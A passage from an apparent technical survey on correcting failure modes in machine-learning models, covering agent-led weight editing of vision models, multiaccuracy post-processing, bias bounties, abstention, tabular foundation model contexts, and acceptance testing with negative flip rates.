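The edits look better by these scores than by overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 100 errors of the targeted kind and 9,000 correct predictions outside the targeted group. An edit that corrects 80% of the errors and breaks 3% of the correct predictions scores 0.77, but it fixes 80 predictions and breaks 270. Across all tasks, including those that moved a concept, editing lowered accuracy on the full test sets by an average of three to four percentage points.

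Ropinski and Kranz also prepared networks for editing, using either a version of the 2020 method or their own method, which simulates the last-layer edits that language models tend to make. Across all tasks, their method raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Claude. The 2020 method reached 0.71 and 0.68, respectively, and the differences between the methods were not significant. Preparation helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit, and hardly at all where they were easy to edit.

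### The weight-editing study of November 2026

Repairing deployment faults is a different test, because correct weights once existed. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in vision models and asked a Claude Opus 5.5 agent to find and undo them. The agent received the weights, 200 to 500 labelled images and some unlabelled ones, and could run the model up to 50 times. It couldn't use gradients or look at an original copy of the model. Except in the first round, the researchers didn't tell it whether the model had a fault.

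Some faults affected the incoming images, for example by inverting their brightness. Others scrambled stored weights or changed the order of the outputs. Nearly all of them have an exact or near-exact inverse. If a layer should compute $wx + b$ but receives $x' = 1 - x$, the correct output is

$$w(1 - x') + b = -w\,x' + (w + b)$$

The agent can therefore repair the model by reversing the sign of the weight and adding $w$ to the constant. The researchers scored each edit by how much of the lost performance it restored:

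$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}$$

They counted a model as repaired if the recovery was at least 0.8. The study comprised 183 runs, 162 on faulty models and 21 on sound ones:

| Task | Faulty models repaired | Faults missed | Sound models edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told of a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 | not tested |
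| Classification, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Vision transformer, with and without reference statistics | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation, main rounds | 26 of 33 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, unfamiliar faults | 15 of 15 | 0 | not tested |
| **Total** | **123 of 162** | **12** | **0 of 21** |

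Without the first round, the agent repaired 82 of 120 models, or 68%. It edited none of the 21 sound models, and none of its edits lowered a score by more than half a percentage point. Fine-tuning on the labelled images lowered the accuracy of sound classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. However, with only 21 sound models, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13%, assuming the runs were independent.

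Whether a repair worked depended largely on the diagnosis. The agent repaired 115 of the 124 models it diagnosed correctly, 8 of the 25 it diagnosed partly correctly, and none of the 13 it diagnosed wrongly. Language models graded the diagnoses against an answer key and written criteria.

Many diagnoses relied on statistics that the model stores about its own activations. In ResNet-50, each normalisation layer keeps the variance $v_c$ that each channel $c$ had during training. An agent can measure the variance $\hat v_c$ on new images and compute

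$$\text{deviation} = \operatorname{median}_c \left| \log \frac{\hat v_c}{v_c} \right|$$

The first layer with an unusually large deviation is a good place to look for the fault. All 12 missed faults were in models without usable reference statistics, nine in the vision transformer and three in the detector. When the researchers gave the agent reference statistics for the transformer, it repaired eight of 12 models and missed no faults. Without them, it repaired four and missed four.

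Sometimes the agent can find the fault from the weights alone. In one case, the researchers had added 6 to the detector's constant for "background", so that it reported too few objects. During ordinary training, the gradients of a softmax layer's constants always sum to zero, so if the constants start near zero, their sum stays near zero under standard gradient descent. The agent found a sum of 6.03, all of it from the background constant, and subtracted it.

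Li and colleagues then tested whether such repairs need an agent. After the six main rounds, they used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write a script that checks a model for a list of possible faults. On the same 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. Neither edited a sound model. For known kinds of fault, a script is therefore nearly as good as the agent, and it runs in seconds to minutes.

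The researchers deliberately chose five kinds of fault that the script didn't cover, such as a layer whose weights had the wrong sign. The agent repaired all 15 models with these faults, and the script repaired four. The researchers acknowledge that adding five more tests would let the script repair them too, but the agent didn't need anyone to anticipate the faults.

When a fault shuffled 256 channels at random, the agent often found the affected layer but not the original order. After repairing a large fault, it tended to attribute the remaining loss to noise and overlook a smaller fault. It couldn't fully restore statistics that a fault had erased, because the deployment images don't contain the original values. The faults were synthetic, and each faulty model was run only once in most rounds.

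This study shows that an agent can repair deployment faults with known inverses, but not that it can repair learned failure modes in the same way. A detector that saw too few hidden bicycles in training has no earlier, correct weights to return to. The experiments by Ropinski and Kranz are more relevant to that problem, and their repairs usually had drawbacks. Li and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which editing removed an obstacle from a network but couldn't add an ability it lacked.

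### Training a model to give better explanations

Explanation-guided learning acts during training instead of editing a finished model. An annotator marks the part of each image that should determine the answer, and the training loss penalises explanations that highlight anything else:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Researchers hope that a network with better saliency maps will also rely on better evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They tied the correct label to one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random.

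Some of the methods they tested constrained the saliency map directly. On average, these increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Using the same annotations to train on additional images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points.

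The researchers also measured accuracy on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut. Training on isolated clothing made the networks rely more on the clothing, most reliably when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It was less effective against the colour cast, which remains on the clothing after it is cut out. For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the value of $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the same shortcut-free test images, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

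An engineer who has marked the bicycles in her photographs should use the marks to create new training images, for example by placing the bicycles on other backgrounds. If she instead trains the model so that its saliency maps match the marks, the maps become less useful as a warning, because they may look right while the model still uses the shortcut.

### Which repair fits which cause

The repairs need very different amounts of data, and each has a typical way of failing:

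| Cause | Remedy | Data needed | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in preprocessing or conversion | Correct the pipeline or apply the inverse to the weights | The original model and a few inputs; without the original, a few hundred images from use and reference statistics | A small fault goes unnoticed, especially behind a larger one |
| Last layer underweights a useful feature | Refit the last layer | Held-out examples with group labels, in equal numbers from each group | Accuracy falls on the common cases where the shortcut helped |
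| Useful feature disappears before the last layer | Fit a classifier to features from all layers | The same balanced examples, preferably more of them | The classifier fits chance patterns among the many features |
| Network processes one known concept wrongly | Rewrite the rule at one layer | One to three pairs of images with masks, plus images for choosing the layer | The edit harms classes that depend on the concept |
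| Network never learned the feature | Train earlier layers further, for example with a low-rank update | Many varied examples of the failure mode, mixed with ordinary ones | The network learns a new shortcut or forgets what it knew |

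## Correcting predictions without changing the weights

A bank that buys credit scores from a supplier can't edit the supplier's model, and a tree ensemble such as XGBoost has no weight matrix for a low-rank update. In both cases, an engineer can still correct the output with a wrapper, which is code around the model that adjusts some of its answers or passes some cases to another model or a person. To build one, the engineer needs the model's predictions, labelled examples and, for most methods, a way to recognise the affected cases when they arrive.

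### Shifting the predictions for a group

The method that Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, propose finds the affected groups as well as correcting them. It applies to a model that predicts the probability $f(x)$ that a label $y$ is 1. The residual $f(x) - y$ is positive when the prediction is too high and negative when it is too low. A model is multiaccurate if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y)\big] \leq \alpha$$

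for every function $c$ in a chosen class. For example, $c$ might be 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else. Including the negative of each function limits errors in both directions, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the cases into those the original model labels 0 and those it labels 1, because the two kinds of error may have different causes.
2. Train a simple model, the auditor, to predict the residuals from the features. Do this for all cases together and for each half, and call the auditor's output $h(x)$.
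3. Choose the audit with the largest average of $h(x)(f(x)-y)$. If this average is at most $\alpha$, stop.
4. Otherwise, change the predictions in that set of cases to $f_{t+1}(x) \propto e^{-\eta h(x)} f_t(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and audit again on fresh labelled examples.

Suppose a credit model gives every applicant in one group a 60% chance of default, but only 20% of them default, so the average residual is 0.4. If the auditor returns 0.4 for the whole group and $\eta = 1$, the odds of default fall from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{-0.4} \approx 1.01$, a probability of about 50%. If the auditor returns the remaining gap in each of the next two rounds, the prediction falls to 43% and then 37%.

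The guarantee covers only groups that the auditor can learn to recognise from the features it receives. It is also weaker for small groups, because the average in the definition runs over all cases. For a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the cases, the average residual can be as large as $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the model could overestimate the default rate by 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of applicants, and the guarantee sets no limit on the error for a group that makes up 1%.

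A model's residuals can average zero over a group even when its decisions are wrong. If half of a group defaults and the model gives every member a 50% chance of default, the residuals cancel out, although the model can't tell the defaulters from the others. Kim and colleagues can limit a group's error rate only if some function in the class closely matches the labels within that group.

Kim and colleagues also prove a "do-no-harm" property for groups the auditor checks. If the original error rate on such a group was $e_0$, the new one is at most $3e_0 + 4\beta$, where $\beta$ can be no smaller than $\alpha/\gamma$. For a group that makes up half of the population and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound allows an error rate of 1% to rise to 11%. They call this bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice.

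Their main experiment used a network that classifies faces as male or female. They corrected it with one of two sets of photographs: LFW+a, which consists mostly of men, and PPB, which has a balance of sexes and skin tones. The auditor received no labels for race or skin colour. For comparison, they also retrained the network's last two layers on the same photographs. The table shows error rates:

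| | Original | After post-processing | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| PPB, darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| PPB, men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The gain for darker-skinned women is large, although the test set contained only about 88 of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't harm groups that the model already classified well, but the error rate for men on LFW+a more than quadrupled. The overall error rate they report for LFW+a after post-processing, 4.1%, is also too low, because their rates for men and women imply 4.9%. The rate was 5.4% before the correction and 3.8% after retraining. Retraining was therefore the better choice here where it was possible, though Kim and colleagues report that post-processing could do better when labelled photographs were very scarce.

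On the Adult census records, Kim and colleagues corrected a neural network using labelled data on 3,017 people and a decision tree as the auditor. The network's error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7% overall and also fell for both sexes, even though neither the network nor the auditor received sex or race as a feature. The researchers acknowledge that part of this gain may have come from a poorly trained starting model.

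### Sending a group to a better model

If the tester already knows which group the model fails on, she can train a separate model for it. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, build a public competition around this idea. Participants earn money by submitting a pair $(g, h)$, where $g$ recognises a group and $h$ is a model that does better on it. Requiring a better model excludes groups that are hard for any model, such as partly covered faces. If the organisers accept the pair, the new model is

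$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Predictions outside the group don't change, so the total error rate falls by the group's share of cases times the improvement within it. Suppose the group makes up 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 20% to 12%. The group's errors fall from 200 to 120, and the total error rate falls by $0.10 \times 8 = 0.8$ percentage points. If the original model made 1,000 errors in all, the total error rate falls from 10% to 9.2%.

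The organisers check each pair on held-out data and accept it if the measured fall in total error is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a precision they choose. Participants can adapt their submissions to earlier verdicts, which makes it easier to find a pair that passes by chance. To rule this out for up to $U$ submissions, except with probability $\delta$, the held-out set needs

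$$n \geq \frac{65 \ln(2U/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}$$

examples. This number grows slowly with the number of submissions, but it is enormous at a useful precision. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, 1,000 submissions and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 690 million. Globus-Harris and colleagues used about 4,400 people in one of their own experiments, so the formal guarantee didn't apply to it. An engineer who tests one patch that she fixed in advance needs far less data. On 10,000 fresh cases, a drop from 200 errors to 120 within the group is too large to be a plausible accident.

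### Groups that overlap

Each accepted pair of a group and a model goes to the top of a decision list. For a new case, the program checks the groups from newest to oldest and uses the model paired with the first group that fits. If none fits, it uses the original model. A later pair can therefore undo an earlier correction for people who belong to both groups.

Suppose the group in the example is young applicants, and somebody then submits a patch for 1,500 self-employed applicants. The second patch cuts the errors on self-employed applicants from 300 to 225. But 300 of these applicants are also young, and the patch raises the errors on them from 36 to 75.

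Globus-Harris and colleagues handle this with repairs. After each patch, the program compares the current model with all its earlier versions on every group already in the list. If an earlier version was sufficiently better for one of them, the program adds a rule that sends that group back to that version. The rule points to a lower place in the list, so it doesn't need a copy of the old models. The program then checks again, because a repair can disturb other groups. In the example, a repair would send all young applicants back to the version before the second patch:

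| Error rate | Young applicants | Self-employed applicants |
|---|---|---|
| After the first patch | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| After the second patch | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| After the repair | 12.0% | 12.4% |

The repair helps both groups because it changes only the answers for people who belong to both. But it has to pass the same check as any other patch, which requires the overall error rate to fall by at least 0.75 percentage points when $\epsilon = 0.01$. The repair removes 39 errors among 10,000 applicants, a drop of only 0.39 points. The program would therefore accept both patches and reject the repair, leaving young applicants with a 15.9% error rate. The formal guarantee allows this, since it only keeps a listed group's error rate within $\epsilon/\mu$ of its best earlier value, where $\mu$ is the group's share of cases. For a group that makes up 10% of cases, that margin is 10 percentage points.

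The order of the patches can also matter. In an experiment on employment in New York, Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted 11 demographic groups in two different orders. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black residents differed by 6.5 points. In Oregon, the error rate for Native people rose when patches for young and middle-aged people entered the list, because the guarantee doesn't cover a group until somebody has submitted it. These experiments started from a deliberately simple model that used the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so the large early improvements are weak evidence of how much a strong model would gain.

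The original claim for the framework is that the process either reaches the best possible model or ends when participants can't find any more improvements. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of bias bounties, overstates this as guaranteed convergence to the best possible model. That model is the best only for the available features and the population in the data. If a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to lower it, Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest collecting better data on that group. The overview also notes a concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings.

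### Leaving a case undecided

When no better model is available, the wrapper can abstain and refer the case to a person, but the model then decides fewer cases. If the bank in the example refers the whole group of 1,000 without patching the model, the model decides the remaining 90% of applications with an error rate of 8.9% (800 of 9,000). At ten minutes each, the referred applications take about 167 hours to review.

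Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs and on how often the reviewers are wrong. Suppose a wrong decision costs $500, a review costs $50, and reviewers get 5% of these cases wrong. The expected cost per case in the group is:

- $100 with the original model ($0.20 \times 500$)
- $75 with a reviewer ($50 + 0.05 \times 500$)
- $60 with the patched model ($0.12 \times 500$)

The patch costs least, although the reviewers make fewer errors. At these prices, referring a case to the reviewers costs less on average than accepting a model's prediction only when the model's chance of error exceeds 15%. This threshold is the review cost divided by the cost of an error, plus the reviewers' error rate.

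A wrapper can also refer any case in which the model's confidence is low, even without a known group. This depends on how well low confidence identifies errors, which it did only moderately well on the chest X-rays. Referral by confidence also misses confident errors. Referring every case that matches the description of a confirmed failure mode catches the confident errors in that group too.

A report on such a system should give the share of cases decided alongside the error rate, because a model that decides only the easiest cases can look nearly perfect. The bank should also check which applicants have to wait. If it refers all recently self-employed applicants, they wait even when the model would have been right. Referral is also impossible when nobody can review the case in time. When a car's model makes an uncertain prediction about a cyclist, the car needs a safe default, such as slowing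 down.

### Correcting a model through its examples

Another way to correct predictions is to change the context given to a tabular foundation model, a transformer pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. The context is a set of labelled rows that the user supplies together with a new row. The model predicts the new row's label without further training, so changing the context changes the predictions while the weights stay the same.

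Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the constrained search that combines gradient steps with a genetic search. They altered the new rows and left the context intact. They then tried to defend the models by altering the context:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack the original rows of one part, using the other four as context.
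3. Put the altered rows into the context in place of the originals, with their correct labels.
4. Repeat for the other parts, then shuffle and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

The table gives the share of positive cases, such as bad loans, that each model identified before and after the attack:

| | Lending Club loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9%, 10.3% | 97.4%, 16.3% | 80.4%, 35.7% |
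| TabPFNv2 | 59.7%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 30.5% |
| TabPFNv2, altered context | 60.4%, 41.2% | 96.2%, 69.4% | 70.7%, 51.5% |
| TabICL, altered context | 60.3%, 39.6% | 97.3%, 75.6% | 76.2%, 54.7% |

Without a defence, the two foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost. The best specialised neural network did much better on the loans, identifying 52.6% after the attack, more than either foundation model did with the defence. Altering the context worked better than fine-tuning the weights on attacked rows, which left TabPFNv2 at 12.0% on the loans. The altered context lowered accuracy on ordinary data by at most 2.1 percentage points.

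The defence was much weaker when Djilani and colleagues built it with the gradient attack alone. TabPFNv2 identified only 25.9% of phishing addresses under the full attack, compared with 25.2% without the defence. The table uses 100 rounds of genetic search, and a longer attack might lower its figures. On the phishing data, the undefended models' scores more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50.

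Keeping the model secret also offers only limited protection. Djilani and colleagues altered loan applications to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, and the same applications reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

Because the context determines the predictions, bad examples can also make the model worse. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) corrupted the context on 24 datasets for three models that started with about 88% accuracy. When they flipped the labels of the examples closest on average to all the others, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for Mitra. Changing the relative weight of the main patterns in the data reduced it by 5.0 to 8.9 points.

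These models aren't always more fragile than ordinary ones. Biloš and colleagues also trained a small neural network from scratch on the same corrupted examples, and several corruptions hurt it at least as much. But flipped labels hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than the network. A team using such a model should control who can edit the context, keep a record of each version and retest the model after every change.

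Neither paper tests whether adding examples can correct an ordinary failure mode, such as errors on recently self-employed applicants. Biloš and colleagues' account of how the models work suggests that the answer could depend on the model. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among a few similar rows, so adding a modest number of correctly labelled self-employed applicants might change the predictions for similar applicants and few others. TabICLv2 behaves as if it compares each new row with the average of each class, and a few extra rows would barely change those averages.

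### When a wrapper is the wrong choice

A wrapper that routes cases by group has to recognise the group at prediction time. For the partly hidden bicycles, this is nearly the same problem as detecting them. If the detector reports nothing, the wrapper has no detection to correct, and a program that could find the hidden bicycles would itself be a better detector. In lending, the bank may be able to identify some groups only later, such as applicants who lose their jobs during the loan. The bank may also have no record of the attribute that defines a group, or the law may forbid using it in the decision.

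Mistakes in recognising the group can remove most of the gain. Suppose the program that identifies the group of 1,000 finds only 800 of its members and wrongly includes 450 of the other 9,000 applicants. The patch removes 64 errors among the 800. If the new model is wrong on 20% of these 450, where the original was wrong on 8.9%, the patch also adds about 50 errors. The total error rate then falls by only 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.8. The engineer should test the patch with the recogniser she will use in practice, since a test on perfectly labelled groups would not reveal this loss.

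Patches also become harder to manage as they accumulate. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the decision list can grow to 200 rules. The correction on the Adult data ran for 50 rounds, each adding another small tree's output. An applicant who asks why they were refused may then get an answer that depends on several models and the order in which engineers added them. If many patches concern the same missing feature or the same gap in the training data, it is better to fix the data and retrain.

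Every patch also depends on the version of the model it was built for. Suppose an update from the supplier lowers the group's error rate from 20% to 9%. The bank's patch still sends the group to another model that is wrong 12% of the time, so it now adds 30 errors per 10,000 applicants, where it used to remove 80.

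## Deciding whether a correction worked

An engineer who has corrected a model, either by changing its weights or by wrapping it, has to decide whether to release the correction. Suppose a detector used to miss 40% of cyclists at night and now misses 10% of those she has tested. She needs to know whether the improvement holds for other cyclists and whether the detector has become worse at anything else. She should write down the limits she will accept before she tests, because a long enough list of results will always contain some improvement. In their study of deployment faults, Li and colleagues logged their measures and expectations before each round and scored every edit on locked test images instead of relying on the agent's own report.

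### The acceptance procedure

The engineer runs the old and the corrected model on the same cases, in this order:

1. **Unseen cases of the same failure mode.** These are real photographs of cyclists at night that neither the search nor the repair used. They catch a model that has only memorised the repair images.
2. **Nearby cases**, such as cyclists at dusk, motorcyclists at night and empty roads at night. They catch a correction that is too narrow and works only in full darkness, or too broad and reports a cyclist wherever there is a small light.
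3. **Ordinary cases**, drawn at random from the model's normal use. They catch side effects.
4. **Other known failure modes.** They catch a correction that undoes an earlier one, as the patch for self-employed applicants did for young applicants.
5. **A fresh search** against the corrected model, with new random seeds and a different generator. It catches failures in places where nobody has test cases yet.

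If the correction fails an early check, she can skip the later ones, which usually take more work.

The first check needs real photographs because the detector can learn the generator's artefacts during correction. Suppose the engineer trained the detector on 2,000 generated images of cyclists at night, and the generator leaves a faint, regular texture in dark areas. All her training images without cyclists are real photographs, so the texture predicts a cyclist perfectly. The detector might miss only 5% of cyclists in new images from the same generator but still miss 36% in real photographs. She can test for this by generating night roads with nobody on them. A detector that relies on the texture will report cyclists there. Adding some of these empty scenes to the repair images makes the texture less predictive of a cyclist.

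The fresh search needs new seeds because the old ones can lead back to inputs the engineer used for the repair. It also needs a different generator because the correction may work only on images from the old one. Failures can also move. After Sagar and colleagues' repair, new but lower error peaks appeared at other transformations.

The engineer should run the old model on every failure that the fresh search finds in the corrected model. If the old model also fails, the first search missed that failure, and if the old model is right, the error is new. This comparison favours the old model, because the search selected inputs on which the corrected one fails. For a fair comparison, she should also search for failures of the old model with the same budget and count how many of those the corrected model gets right.

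### Net benefit

Suppose cyclists at night make up 2% of the detector's cases, where a case is either a road user to detect or an empty stretch of road to leave alone. If a failure mode has a share $p$ of all cases, its error rate falls from $e_0$ to $e_1$, and the error rate on all other cases rises by $s$, the overall error rate falls by

$$p\,(e_0 - e_1) - (1-p)\,s$$

The correction cuts the error rate from 40% to 10% on the failure mode, which makes up 2% of inputs, so overall error falls by $0.02 \times 30 = 0.6$ percentage points. If the correction also raises the error rate on the other 98% by half a point, that adds 0.49 points overall and leaves a net reduction of 0.11. If it raises that rate by a full point, that adds 0.98 points and overall error increases by 0.38. The two effects cancel when the error rate on the other 98% rises by about 0.61 points.

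A limit on side effects should therefore depend on how common the failure mode is. Li and colleagues counted an edit as harmful if it lowered a model's score by more than half a point. That was reasonable for the faults they planted, many of which lowered the score by far more. Under the same limit, a correction that makes this detector 0.38 points worse would count as harmless.

These calculations treat all errors as equally serious, but the result can reverse if some are worse than others. Suppose the new errors are false alarms that make the car brake gently, and a missed cyclist is 20 times as serious. In 10,000 cases, the correction removes 60 missed cyclists, which are equivalent to 1,200 false alarms. Even with a full percentage point of new error, it adds only 98 false alarms, so the engineer should accept it. The same holds whenever a missed cyclist is more than about 1.6 times as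 serious as a false alarm.

A correction can reduce the number of errors and still make the car more dangerous. This could happen if the corrected model detects the 60 cyclists that the old model missed but adds half a point of new error, in the form of 49 missed pedestrians. The old model may have missed each cyclist for only a single video frame, while the corrected model may miss each pedestrian for two seconds.

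The average also doesn't show whom the new errors affect. If all 49 involve the 100 wheelchair users among the 10,000 cases, the correction has created a failure mode and raised their error rate by 49 percentage points. The engineer should group the new errors by their properties, just as she grouped the original failures.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For $N$ cases with correct labels $y_i$, the negative flip rate is

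$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\big)$$

A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The change in the overall error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so a small change can hide many flips in both directions. The correction with half a point of new error might look like this:

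| | Cases | Newly right | Newly wrong | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists at night | 200 | 64 | 4 | −60 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 30 | 79 | +49 |
| Total | 10,000 | 94 | 83 | −11 |

The old model made 80 errors on cyclists at night, and the new one corrects 64 of them, or 80%. A net measure would also subtract the four new errors in that group and give 75%. A report should state which measure it uses. The side effects are the changes in the second row, including the 30 improvements. The negative flips are the 83 newly wrong cases, four of which are inside the failure mode.

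The improvement on cyclists at night is clear, but the overall gain isn't. If the correction were equally likely to fix a case and to break one, chance would produce a difference of 11 or more between the two totals over 40% of the time. The 95% interval for the new error on other cases is about 0.3 to 0.7 points, which includes the break-even point of 0.61. The engineer would need more than 50,000 cases to show that a gain of 0.11 points is real.

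Two models can differ on many cases even if neither is better. Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on ImageNet. Their error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but the first network was right and the second wrong on 6.44% of all test images, so about a fifth of the second network's errors were new. A search against the corrected model alone would therefore turn up "new" failures even if the correction had done no harm.

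Negative flips matter because users learn what a model gets right and build other software around it. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software that starts to mislabel old pictures after an update. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks, using the term "robustness negative flips" for losses of robustness after an update. A tester who has attacked a credit model with a constrained search should therefore repeat the attack after each correction.

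### What language models' edits cost

Ropinski and Kranz also report the side effects of language models' edits in each setting of their benchmark. Five language models edited classifiers in nine combinations of dataset, task and network. For each request, the editor could run the network up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits. The researchers scored the result on test images the editor could not access. They scored more than 2,600 attempts, including side experiments.

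The table gives Claude Opus 5.5's average results on the tasks that corrected existing errors, for networks with ordinary training. Each row covers eight or nine attempts. The first three rows are confusions between two classes, and the last two are sketches that the network misclassified:

| Dataset and network | Targeted errors corrected | Other correct predictions broken | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
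|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 61% | 1.4% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 62% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 45% | 1.4% | −1.0 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78% | 5.7% | −3.4 |
| PACS, ViT-B/16 | 88% | 7.0% | −4.1 |

The edits that corrected the largest share of targeted errors also lowered accuracy the most. In the last row, the network was 90.0% accurate before the edit. The edit broke 7% of its correct predictions, which lowered accuracy by roughly six percentage points, while the errors it corrected raised accuracy by only about two. The benchmark's main score for this row is still 0.81, the best in the table. The edit may still be good for someone who uses the classifier only on sketches, because the targeted errors would be a much larger share of their cases.

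The average loss of three to four points, which Li and colleagues also cite, includes the tasks that moved a concept to another class. On those tasks, a successful edit slightly lowers the measured accuracy because the test still uses the original labels. Claude's average losses ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 points across the 36 combinations of setting and training method. Preparing a network for editing didn't solve the problem either.

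Claude and GPT-6 Astra usually reached most of their final score with the first edit, but that edit lowered accuracy by about 10 points for Claude and 5 to 10 for GPT-6 Astra. Later edits recovered much of the loss. An engineer who looked only at the targeted errors might have stopped after the first edit, when the accuracy loss was greatest.

The 64 reference images each editor received are too few for an acceptance test. An edit that breaks 1% of correct predictions would leave the predictions on all 64 unchanged more than half the time. The editors also used these images to choose their edits, so results will tend to look better on them than on new images.

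### How practitioners judge readiness

A year after their study with the bird classifier, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Faulty or Ready?* about how they decide whether an image model is ready for use. The researchers described a hypothetical model that names rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, for blind people. An intern had trained it on pictures from the web, but its users would take their own photographs at home. The practitioners received the model's test accuracy, its confusion matrix and some example images.

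The participants had no common standard. One wanted accuracy above 95% because users' safety was at stake. Others would compare the model with an existing one or with how often people agree on the answer, and some would leave the decision to the client. Nobody gave a precise way to judge how serious a failure was or when a trade-off between failures was acceptable. The acceptance procedure requires the engineer to decide both before she sees the results.

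Participants often planned to test a suspected cause of a failure by making a correction and checking whether the model improved. Only three described another kind of test, such as masking part of an image and seeing whether the prediction changed. A higher score after a correction doesn't show which answers have become wrong, and Balayn and colleagues found few practical tools for comparing versions of a model.

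Few participants thought of failures outside the test set. Only two, both experienced, mentioned robustness to natural changes such as dimmer light, although the scenario strongly implied that users' photographs would differ from the training images. Three-quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures only when interviewers prompted them. A team that works this way would probably skip the fresh search.

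Some of the participants' informal judgements were sensible. Experienced participants excused individual errors that a person might also make, such as confusing a kitchen with a dining room, which is a rough way of assessing both the severity of the errors and the labels. One participant accepted an error on an unusual bathroom, guessing that such bathrooms were one in a million. A random sample of users' photographs could check that guess. The interviews lasted about an hour and concerned an imaginary model, so they are better evidence of what practitioners consider than of what they do before a real release.

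### When to stop patching and retrain

In the interviews, corrections usually ended in retraining, often with more or different data. Retraining can remove the cause of a failure, but it also changes many answers that were right. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, it turned 6.44% of all cases from right to wrong without improving accuracy. The patch for cyclists at night broke 0.83% of cases, so about eight such patches would do as much damage as retraining if each broke different cases. These figures will vary, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors in total, which limits how many can be new. For a larger network, whose two versions were both 78.3% accurate, Yan and colleagues estimated that retraining turned 5.2% of cases from right to wrong.

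A single failure mode with a known cause is usually a reason to patch. Retraining is the better choice when many patches address the same gap in the training data. It is also better when each new search finds about as many serious failures as the last, because the patches are then mostly replacing old errors with new ones. Another sign that retraining is needed is that a new patch passes only if the engineer adds exceptions for earlier patches.

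The engineer can reduce negative flips during retraining by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues add this term to the usual loss:

$$\sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i)\big]\; D\big(z^{\text{new}}(x_i),\, z^{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two models' outputs $z$. Every example has weight $\alpha$, and those that the old model got right have an additional weight $\beta$. The best version reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. If $\alpha$ is too large, though, the new model will also reproduce the old one's errors, including the failure mode that the retraining should remove.

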